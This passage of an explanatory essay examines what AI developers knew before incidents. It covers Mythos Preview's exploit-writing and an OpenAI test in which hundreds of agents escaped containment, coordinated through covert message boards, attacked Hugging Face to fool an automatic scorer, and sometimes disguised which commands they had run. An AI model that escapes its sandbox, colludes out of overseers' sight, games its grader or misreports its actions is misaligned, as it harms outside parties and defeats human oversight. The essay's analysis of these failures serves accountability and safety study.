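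Marcus was right about the Firefox test, and Anthropic had disclosed the missing defences in a footnote. Carlini and colleagues also reported a browser exploit that got through the sandbox, but they couldn't publish the details before the flaws were repaired. Better evidence came in May from ExploitBench, the test on which Mythos Preview took control of a browser component in 21 of 41 cases. That test kept the component's own sandbox switched on. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview escaped it in over half of the cases and that no other model they tested could do so reliably. Marcus's objection was reasonable in April but much weaker by June.

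The comparison with smaller models is less convincing. Newport cited an experiment in which eight cheap models all recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as an impressive find. A reader commented on the article that Aisle, the security company behind the experiment, had shown the models the flawed code directly, often with a hint. Aisle itself called the results an upper limit on what these models could do in a fully autonomous search. A model that called all code flawed would also have passed the test, whereas Mythos Preview had to search through whole projects, where almost all the code is fine.

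Newport had a better argument about whether the ability was new. He pointed out that GPT-4 could exploit most of the known flaws it was tested on in a 2024 study, and that Opus 4.6 had already found hundreds of unknown ones. He also described Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, as solid incremental progress. But that benchmark measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws, not whether it can turn flaws into working attacks, which is where the big change occurred. The increase is also larger than it sounds, since the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

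Khlaaf's complaint about missing evidence was hard to answer in April because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe them. Anthropic extrapolated its claim of thousands of serious flaws from 198 reports that outside contractors had checked. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic sends them the flaws that look most severe first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. Carlini and colleagues made their estimate conditional on contractors getting similar results for the remaining reports.

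Carlini and colleagues also published hashes of some of the reports. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but once the document is public, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the author had exactly that document when the hash was published. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that until the reports are public, the files could be empty.

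Critics mainly suspected Anthropic's motives, and Project Glasswing did give some of the richest companies in the world access to the model. But Anthropic gave up the income from a general release, and a public launch would have let hackers demonstrate the model's abilities for the company. Some people who believed the results still thought Anthropic had handled the announcement badly. It mostly compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, and it could have let independent testers publish first.

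Anthropic's later releases fit the plan it had announced. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that the company wanted to develop safeguards and then make models of this class widely available. In June it released a successor in two configurations, and in September it made Claude Fable 5.1 available for general use, with safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks. If Anthropic had invented the danger for publicity in April, as a sceptic might suspect, it would have had little reason to keep restricting the same tasks five months later.

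The charge of exaggeration is therefore wrong about the central claim, that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. It is more justified when applied to how Anthropic counted its results.

### Evidence about what a developer knew

To decide between concealment, exaggeration, oversight and unavoidable surprise, investigators need evidence from inside the company, most of it with dates attached.

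| Evidence | What to look for | What is public about Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | A prediction earlier or more specific than the company admits | Broad warnings in October 2025 and March 2026 |
| Training choices | Tasks that directly rewarded the ability | Deliberate training in programming; earlier work on finding and repairing flaws |
| Tests | A result older than the company's account, or a standard test that it skipped | Old tests became too easy, so staff tried real software, from about March |
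| Conduct on discovery | Delay, deleted records, or different stories for different audiences | A restricted release six weeks after internal use began |
| Who gained | Whether the people making the claim profited from it | Publicity and large partners, but no income from a general release |

An internal forecast can support several of the readings. If managers saw an accurate forecast and later denied having seen it, that is concealment. If one researcher wrote it and nobody followed it up, that suggests an oversight. If many competent researchers made forecasts and all of them were far too low, the surprise was probably unavoidable. Investigators need all the forecasts, including the inaccurate ones, because in a company with hundreds of researchers someone will have predicted almost any outcome.

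A developer's gain from a capability it called unexpected is the weakest kind of evidence that its surprise was insincere, because companies try to profit from honest discoveries too. The developer's training choices are stronger evidence. If Anthropic's training tasks for Mythos Preview turned out to include rewards for working exploits, its April statement would be false, regardless of what anyone had expected.

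The public evidence doesn't fit well with simple concealment, since Anthropic had twice warned in public about the direction of progress. There is better evidence that Anthropic overlooked something, but it mostly concerns the model's reckless behaviour in internal use and the problems that Anthropic found late in its own evaluations. Anthropic most likely expected the hacking ability, but got it sooner and in a stronger form than it had predicted.

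Developers could make such questions easier to answer by using hashes for forecasts as well as for flaws. Before each training run, a company could write down what it expected the model to be able to do, publish a hash of the document, and release the document itself after launch. It would have to commit to releasing every forecast, because otherwise it could write several contradictory ones and reveal only the one that came true.

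### Why a claim of surprise proves little

Suppose a company announces that its model has an alarming ability and that it had no idea this was coming. Before it spoke, an investigator thought there was a 20% chance that it had known and hidden the fact, and an 80% chance that it was honestly surprised. The odds of concealment were therefore 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Bayes' rule says how the statement should change them:

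new odds = old odds × P(statement if concealing) / P(statement if surprised)

Nearly every company that was hiding its knowledge would claim to be surprised, say 95%, and so would most honestly surprised companies, perhaps 90%. The odds of concealment therefore go from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 0.26, which raises the probability from 20% to 21%. The claim barely changes the estimate because liars and honest companies are about equally likely to make it.

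The investigator could next search the company's records for an internal forecast of the ability, dated before training. A search would probably find one in 60% of cases of concealment but only 3% of cases of honest surprise, where it might be one employee's speculation that nobody else read. Finding one multiplies the odds of concealment by 20, which raises its chance to 84%. If a full search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 10%.

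If the company chooses which records to hand over, finding nothing is much weaker evidence that its surprise was honest. A company with something to hide would leave out the damaging document, so an empty search would be almost as likely under concealment as under honest surprise, and the probability would stay near 21%.

A statement can still be good evidence of sincerity if a developer trying to deceive would rarely make it. One example is Anthropic's admission that it had been at risk of underestimating Mythos Preview's abilities.

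### Elliptic curves and diesel engines

People suspected hidden intent behind technical choices long before Mythos Preview. One famous case turned out to have an ordinary explanation, while another did involve deception.

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a widely used way of protecting data that depends on a few large numbers everyone shares. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seeds" used to calculate some of these numbers for a standard adopted in 2000, and didn't explain where the seeds came from. Some cryptographers suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found one that produced a curve it secretly knew how to break. The NSA had the skill and an obvious motive to do this, and the lack of an explanation made them more suspicious.

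In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that one of its models had found the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator initialized from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026) that he reproduced the result. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible but doesn't rule one out, since somebody could have run the generator many times and kept a result they liked.

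In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads than in official laboratory tests. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions were the cause. Regulators kept testing, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software that recognised official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. It later pleaded guilty to American criminal charges, including obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

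Volkswagen also claimed that something unexpected had happened. Regulators had good reason to doubt it, because an accidental fault would rarely make a car run clean in the laboratory but not on the road. Software that checks whether a test is under way is even harder to explain as an accident. The suspicion about the seeds had no comparable evidence behind it, only a motive and a missing explanation.

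The public evidence about Mythos Preview is more like the case of the seeds. Anthropic had a motive to impress people, and it has kept quiet about the research behind the jump, though it also has an ordinary commercial reason to do so. Evidence comparable to Volkswagen's software would be something like a set of training tasks that rewarded working exploits, or a test result from before February that Anthropic left out of its account. Only someone with access to Anthropic's training records could check for either.

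## Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, about 700 AI agents went beyond their test environment and took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its servers and took login credentials, private code and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone outside the test.

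Most of the evidence about what Anthropic expected of Mythos Preview is still private. OpenAI has published more about the Hugging Face intrusion, including a dated account of what its staff noticed beforehand. Some of them saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the intrusion, but the company kept running the tests.

### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. The "message board" was part of an internal service that agents had started using, without permission, to leave each other notes.

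| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Did it reach people who could stop the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent used the message board, and agents went online without permission | An internal team | Apparently not |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents using the board during a hacking test | On-call responders | Yes; the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop |
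| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service | Incident responders and their leaders | Yes, but the leaders didn't know about the board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as the report shows | No |
| July 19 | Another alert led responders to the agents | Security staff | Yes; they began stopping the tests within six hours |
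| July 20–21 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face, and then told the public | Senior leaders | Yes |

In May, the team saw agents contact each other and go online, both of which OpenAI's restrictions were supposed to prevent. WIRED asked why nobody seemed to have told the executives responsible for security. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

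The response on June 27 is harder to excuse because the responders knew more. They traced the alert to ExploitGym, the same test that led to the break-in two weeks later, and found that agents were using the board and moving through the internal network. OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue. Models are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym, so the staff may have thought that signs of an attack just meant the test was working.

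In early July, OpenAI's responders took the internal service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and reported it to the service's maker. This was competent handling of an ordinary security breach. But rebuilding the service also erased the message board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. A day later, agents were online again and had set up a new board. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He must have meant the people leading the response, because other staff had known since May.

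OpenAI's records contained further warnings that nobody had read. When the company reviewed its training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. It also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A tester who looked at the old scores could have removed those tasks or watched runs on them more closely.

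OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But after studying the incident, OpenAI improved the monitors it used in its investigation, so they should be unusually good at recognising this particular case.

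Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the attack on July 16 without naming a culprit, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected.

### What OpenAI said

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". The statement didn't mention that staff had caught agents getting around their restrictions at least three times between May and early July. Whoever wrote it may not have known this, since OpenAI had discovered its role in the attack only the day before. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's reporting law didn't require OpenAI to disclose the incident.

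OpenAI published the damaging details about May and June itself, which is some evidence against concealment. This evidence is weaker because 15 state attorneys general had told the company in early August to retain its records about the incident (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI therefore had to expect that investigators might find the earlier warnings anyway.

OpenAI also described its failure differently in two documents published on the same day. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post, says that they should have. The post's wording goes beyond saying that an earlier response was possible and comes close to admitting fault. The difference could matter to investigators. WIRED reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that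 week for information about the incident.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three researchers from outside AI safety organisations investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

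The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and agreed to answer seven questions, all about the agents, the instructions they received and the test. OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The review excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators couldn't run the model that had led the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly for its own researchers too.

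They also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. Wijk and colleagues admit that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. In July, according to The Decoder, METR had proposed going further by allowing outside experts to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

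The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted, and they reported almost no redactions that mattered to their conclusions. Their report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did in July, but it can't confirm what OpenAI's staff knew in May or June. For that, the public depends on OpenAI's account and on what employees have told journalists.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

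People at OpenAI had thought about this kind of risk. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that the job had focused partly on what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure they use. Herbert-Voss called this a really difficult problem to defend against, and now has a commercial interest in the subject as head of a company that does automated hacking for security. On July 1, ten days before the break-in, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" by seizing control of a machine. The Stack explains that his talk was about making each agent's test machine harder to escape, but the failure occurred elsewhere in the system.

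Models had also escaped before. The day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In April, an early version of Mythos Preview had broken out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then gone further than asked. The Decoder reported that an anonymous OpenAI employee had told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them".

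The most serious allegation comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. According to OODA Loop's account of the report, some of them said OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after tests in which models escaped and attempted real-world damage. The attack frightened staff in testing and security but did not surprise them. If the sources are right, someone predicted the event in some detail. But they are anonymous and spoke after the attack, when people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was, so a memo dated before the attack would be much stronger evidence.

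OpenAI also left out some standard precautions. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that high-security tests normally use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. He said people could also have vetted the software the agents needed and put it somewhere the agents could read but not change. OpenAI replies that it had tested its environment and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. This is a weak defence. Engineers use several layers of protection because any one of them may have an unknown flaw, and OpenAI was running these tests to find out how good its models were at exploiting flaws.

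Clearer instructions might have helped as well. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report doesn't include the instructions it gave the agents.

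On the other side is the surprise of people who study these risks for a living. Cotra wrote afterwards that she had been very wrong about five things when she began investigating:

- She expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or several working under one original agent, and found 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.
- She thought that the "notes" in news reports might be a misunderstanding, but the agents had several working channels.
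- She assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test. They had already worked out how to produce those, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.
- She didn't expect agents to risk failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the group.
- She hadn't previously seen sophisticated attempts by agents to cover up misbehaviour. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, though only in small tests.

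Cotra's surprise about the messaging does little to excuse OpenAI, because its staff had information she lacked. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. If the staff had lacked that information too, it would seem harsh to blame them for not foreseeing an incident that an expert couldn't picture correctly even after reading OpenAI's first statement about it.

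Other developers also failed to keep their agents contained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed afterwards that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and WIRED adds the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. This suggests that such incidents are easy to miss, but it could also mean the whole industry was careless. Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. As far as is publicly known, none of these companies had an alert like the one OpenAI's responders investigated on June 27.

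*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new and lists public warnings going back to November 2025. That month, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80–90% of the work in several operations. People chose the targets in that case, so the April escape of Mythos Preview is a much better precedent. The essay concedes that OpenAI's model was unusual in finding and exploiting an unknown flaw.

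### One escape, or hundreds of agents acting together

How foreseeable the attack was depends on how specifically it is described. OpenAI had foreseen that an agent might escape from a test and do something it shouldn't, and its engineer had described something close to this on stage. Its staff had already seen agents in separate tests share information and go online without permission. But nobody seems to have published a prediction that about 700 agents would organise themselves and attack another company for three days.

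The broad description is mostly the right one for judging OpenAI's precautions. A test environment with no route to the internet would contain 700 agents as effectively as one, so the company could have prevented the attack without imagining that agents would cooperate.

The narrower description matters more for judging how staff responded to the message board. If 1,200 agents work separately and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a way out, there is a 45% chance that at least one will escape, and the average number of escapes is 0.6. If the agents can tell each other what they find, one success can let out all 1,200, and the average rises to about 540. The board therefore made an escape far more dangerous, but someone who thought of the agents as separate could see it as a curiosity.

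### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied official reports on accidents for his book *Man-made Disasters* (1978). He found that a disaster usually has an incubation period, when events that contradict people's beliefs about the danger build up unnoticed or misunderstood. In 1966, for example, a heap of waste from a coal mine slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people. Local people had complained about the heaps for years, but the council and the National Coal Board passed the complaints between them, and nobody properly checked whether the heap was stable.

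Turner gave several reasons why people miss such warnings. For example, different groups may each have part of the information, or a more obvious problem may distract everyone.

Scattered information can make inaction seem reasonable to everyone involved. Suppose three teams each start out thinking that there is a 1% chance that agents are working together to escape. Each team then sees something that would be more likely if they were: 5 times as likely for one team, 6 times for another and 10 times for the last. Separately, the teams will put the chance at about 5%, 6% and 9%, and may carry on. If the observations are independent, someone who knew about all three would calculate the odds as

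(1/99) × 5 × 6 × 10 ≈ 3

which is a probability of about 75%.

This fits much of what happened at OpenAI. One team knew about the board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. The outage was also a good decoy because it had a clear cause and a clear repair. Once staff had made the repair, they could reasonably think they had dealt with the problem.

Turner's theory explains June 27 less well. The responders had already connected the alert, the message board and the hacking test, yet the on-call staff advised against stopping. They may not have known that agents had reached the internet in May, but scattered information can't be the whole explanation.

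### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Starting with the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers sometimes found that hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but the engineers studied it and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the next case of damage seem more normal. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them.

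Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the managers had followed their procedures and hadn't knowingly broken rules or risked lives. Over the years, those procedures had led them to treat a warning sign as routine.

OpenAI shows hints of this. The company describes cheating by its models as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to patch, and the employee who spoke to TIME described escapes similarly. If staff were used to agents misbehaving and to fixing each problem as it came up, that would help explain the June 27 decision and the decision to resume testing on July 7, two days after they discovered that agents controlled an internal service.

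But the evidence is thin. NASA's engineers recorded their reasons for accepting the damage over more than four years, and Vaughan could read them. OpenAI's public account covers less than three months and contains one clear decision to tolerate what the agents were doing. In early July, staff treated the takeover of the service as a security incident rather than accepting it as normal.

The notes that responders wrote on June 27 could help decide between the two theories. Notes saying that agents did this sort of thing all the time would support Vaughan's theory. Turner's would fit better if the responders treated the board as a new, isolated oddity because nobody had told them about May.

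The theories also imply different remedies, and OpenAI is trying both. To bring scattered information together, it is setting up a single process for reporting misbehaviour by models and plans to specify more clearly which teams must respond. To stop staff from getting used to warning signs, it now expects responders to pause the activity behind any alert in the most severe category unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have helped in June only if someone had classed the alert as severe.

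## How people judge intent after harm is done

Anyone who now judges OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let the tests continue knows that its agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later, but the staff who made it did not know this would happen. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge whoever caused a harm, and how knowing the outcome affects that judgement. More recently they have run similar experiments about AI.

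### From harm to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as the result of a series of questions. In this "path model", the answer to each question determines what the observer asks next. An observer might ask these questions about the imaginary company whose caption-writing model helped a man find a former partner who was hiding from him.

1. Has something happened that should not have? A stalker has found his victim, so yes.
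2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, the observer may be upset but has nobody to blame. Here the man caused it, and the company contributed by selling the model.
3. Did they do it intentionally? The man did. The company did not.
4. For the man, the observer asks about his reasons, which could make the act seem better or worse.
5. For the company, the observer asks whether it should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. To be able to prevent a harm, the company must be able to foresee it and have some means of stopping it.

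Foreseeability therefore matters most once an observer has decided that the harm was unintentional.

To test the order in which people ask questions, Guglielmo and Malle briefly described bad events and let people ask for more information. People mostly asked about causes first, then about intention, and then, if the act was intentional, about reasons. The same pattern appeared when people had two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information, so they don't seem to need deliberation to follow it. Monroe and Malle also found that people lowered their blame as readily as they raised it when they learned new facts.

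The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks observers react to the person and the outcome first, and then interpret the evidence to justify the blame they already want to assign. In his 1992 experiment, participants read about a driver who caused a crash while speeding home to hide either cocaine or a present for his parents. They judged him to be more of a cause of the crash when he was hiding cocaine. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have assumed he drove faster or paid less attention in that version, which Alicke didn't measure. Either way, a company with an unattractive motive is likely to look more careless, but that judgment is reasonable only if the motive is evidence of what precautions it took.

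The path model also works fairly well for accidents involving AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors judged whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so, then divided the fault. When two parties both contributed to the harm unintentionally and one met more of these conditions, that party got at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. The model was much worse at predicting amounts. Parties that met the same conditions got shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

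### When a side effect counts as intentional

A company that does harm is usually trying to do something else, such as make money. Whether people call a foreseen side effect intentional depends on whether it is good or bad.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. They start the program, and the environment suffers. In the second version, the program helps the environment instead, and the chairman is just as indifferent to that. Among people who read the first version, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those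 who read the second said that he had helped it intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends soldiers to the top of it. In one version he knows this will put them into the line of fire, and in the other he knows it will take them out of it. 77% of people said he intentionally put the soldiers into the line of fire, while 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was harmful and 1.4 for praise when it was helpful.

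Under the Model Penal Code's categories, the chairman in both stories acted with knowledge but without the purpose of affecting the environment. Most participants nevertheless applied the word "intentionally" to only one of them. This difference is now called the Knobe effect, and Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler write in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that researchers have reproduced it with other stories, languages and populations.

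Researchers disagree about why people say the chairman in Knobe's experiment harmed the environment intentionally, when the harm was only a side effect of seeking profit. Knobe suggested that people's moral judgement of the side effect influences whether they call it intentional. Others think people use the word because denying it would seem to clear him of blame. Guglielmo and Malle found some support for this second view in 2010. When they let participants choose the most accurate of several descriptions of what the chairman had done, 86% chose "knowingly" and 1% chose "intentionally".

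Sytsma and colleagues tested this explanation by letting people blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional. They asked 67 people to rank four statements about him. Most (52%) gave the top rank to the statement that he had harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Only 21% chose the statement that he deserved blame but had not harmed the environment intentionally. If people had been saying "intentionally" just to express disapproval, more of them should have ranked that statement first.

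These results are compatible if people think "intentionally" is true of the chairman but "knowingly" describes him best. So if most people in a poll say a developer caused some harm intentionally, they might mean only that the developer knew the harm would happen.

On another view, people are responding to the chairman's indifference and aren't making a mistake. He says he doesn't care in both stories, but most people would be reluctant to damage the environment, so someone who goes ahead without reluctance has accepted the damage, whereas someone who doesn't care about a benefit isn't trying to produce it. In support of this, Malle and colleagues report that the difference between good and bad side effects shrank or disappeared in studies that measured what participants inferred about things like the person's desires. Knobe's experiments can't settle the question, because the chairman and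 the lieutenant are indifferent in every version. A chairman who regretted the harm and paid to reduce it would be a better test, and a closer match for a developer that publishes warnings and builds safeguards before it releases a model.

### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias makes an event seem to have been more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimate how likely each of four endings had been. Those who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Groups told of a different ending also rated that ending as more likely. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but knowing it still affected their estimates.

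Because of outcome bias, people judge a decision partly by its result, even when they know the odds. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon who decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, although 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants thought the decision was better if the man lived than if he died. They knew everything relevant that the surgeon knew, and those the researchers asked said outcomes shouldn't count.

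Outcomes also affect blame when an AI system makes the decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, told 406 people about a hospital whose AI system had classed a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. She waited eight hours, and then either saw a doctor and got medicine or had a heart attack and died. The system made the same decision in both versions, but participants blamed the hospital, the developer and the system more if she died. The effect was largest for the hospital. Her death explained about 7% of the variation in blame for the hospital that other factors in the experiment did not explain, compared with about 2% for the developer.

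Malle and colleagues doubt that outcome bias is a serious distortion. They cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, so severity accounted for about 3% of the variation in blame. They also argue that it is sensible to infer more carelessness from a worse result, since a driver who kills a pedestrian was probably going faster than one who bumps into him. This is a good defence when the facts are unclear, but it is weaker for Baron and Hershey's surgeon, because the participants already knew the risk he took. Philosophers have separately argued about whether luck should affect blame at all.

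Hindsight bias makes harm seem more likely than it did beforehand, which is a problem for anyone judging a developer because foreseeability depends largely on how likely the harm was. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Another group learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% found the city negligent. Instructions warning people about hindsight didn't help.

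Suppose a developer's staff write 200 warnings a year and two come true. After an incident, investigators find the warning that predicted it and wonder how anyone could have ignored it. But a manager who read that warning beforehand, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest, would have been right to give it a 1% chance. Even that chance may have justified a check that took little effort.

### Who gets blamed when an AI system does the harm

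The most detailed experiments on this are in Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). British and American participants read versions of a story in which an AI system, or a person dealing with one, steals millions by hacking accounts at a bank. They then rated how far each party had caused the loss, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it, on separate scales from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives the average ratings for cause, blame and foreseeability, in that order.

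| What happened | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack | 42 / 45 / 38 | 80 / 78 / 68 | Not in story |
| User orders the hack | 82 / 87 / 81 | 62 / 47 / 52 | Not in story |
| User asks for money for a political campaign; AI decides to hack | 51 / 50 / 42 | 80 / 74 / 69 | Not in story |
| User mentions the campaign; AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 / 49 / 41 | 78 / 73 / 69 | Not in story |
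| AI orders the hack; user carries it out | 84 / 87 / 76 | 56 / 57 / 65 | Not in story |
| AI asks for money; user decides to hack | 93 / 94 / 81 | 27 / 26 / 32 | Not in story |
| User orders the hack; developer had ignored a test result | 86 / 88 / 71 | 54 / 49 / 53 | 78 / 78 / 81 |
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack; developer had tested too little | 38 / 36 / 25 | 73 / 68 / 61 | 82 / 82 / 62 |
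| User orders the hack; AI has two parts | 89 / 93 / 82 | Language model 52 / 48 / 50; tool that acts 57 / 50 / 51 | Not in story |
| User asks for money; AI with two parts decides to hack | 25 / 28 / 18 | Language model 69 / 70 / 57; tool that acts 78 / 79 / 64 | Not in story |

If only the human or only the AI system chose to commit the crime, people put more blame on the one that made the choice. If one ordered the hack and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more in either role. Whether the AI system chose only the method or also the goal made almost no difference. In the first study, where participants also explained their ratings, 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy, 18% a broken norm and 6% capability.

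Adding a negligent developer to the story where the AI system decides to hack lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though that version also had the user leave the system unsupervised to go grocery shopping. The system's own blame hardly changed. So people were willing to blame the developer for a crime it had neither wanted nor ordered.

Lima and colleagues found that blaming the machine didn't take blame away from the developer. Participants varied a great deal in whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all, and this was a better predictor of how much they blamed the AI system than anything the system had done. In one study, the researchers told some participants that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control people thought the developer had. The public may therefore be unmoved when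 a developer says it never trained a model to do something.

In three studies with 1,153 participants in total, Lima and colleagues found that an ordinary explanation of an AI system's decision made no overall difference to how much people blamed anyone, although some experts hope such explanations will make it easier to hold people responsible. But when a hiring system's explanation was that it had rejected an applicant because she was a woman, people blamed the developer much more and the company using the system somewhat more, though they didn't blame the system more. Across the studies, unfairness mattered most for blame of developers, and harmfulness mattered most for blame of users. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to control, since developers determine how a system makes decisions and users choose where to apply it.

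Courts can't hold an AI system at fault, so any blame that jurors would put on it has to go elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues studied where it goes by letting mock jurors blame the AI system and then telling them that the law didn't allow it. Before they were told, 36% of the jurors gave the system some of the fault. One juror assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the system, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. If the company had taken over the system's share, it would have ended up with 55%. Instead, the juror lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

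That juror was unusual, but in 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the system, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. Much of this could be because everyone's share grew in proportion. Even allowing for that, the victim or the user got extra blame in 27% of cases. Blaming the machine can therefore benefit the company behind it, although Lima and colleagues saw no such effect when people rated each party separately.

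### What the developer knew

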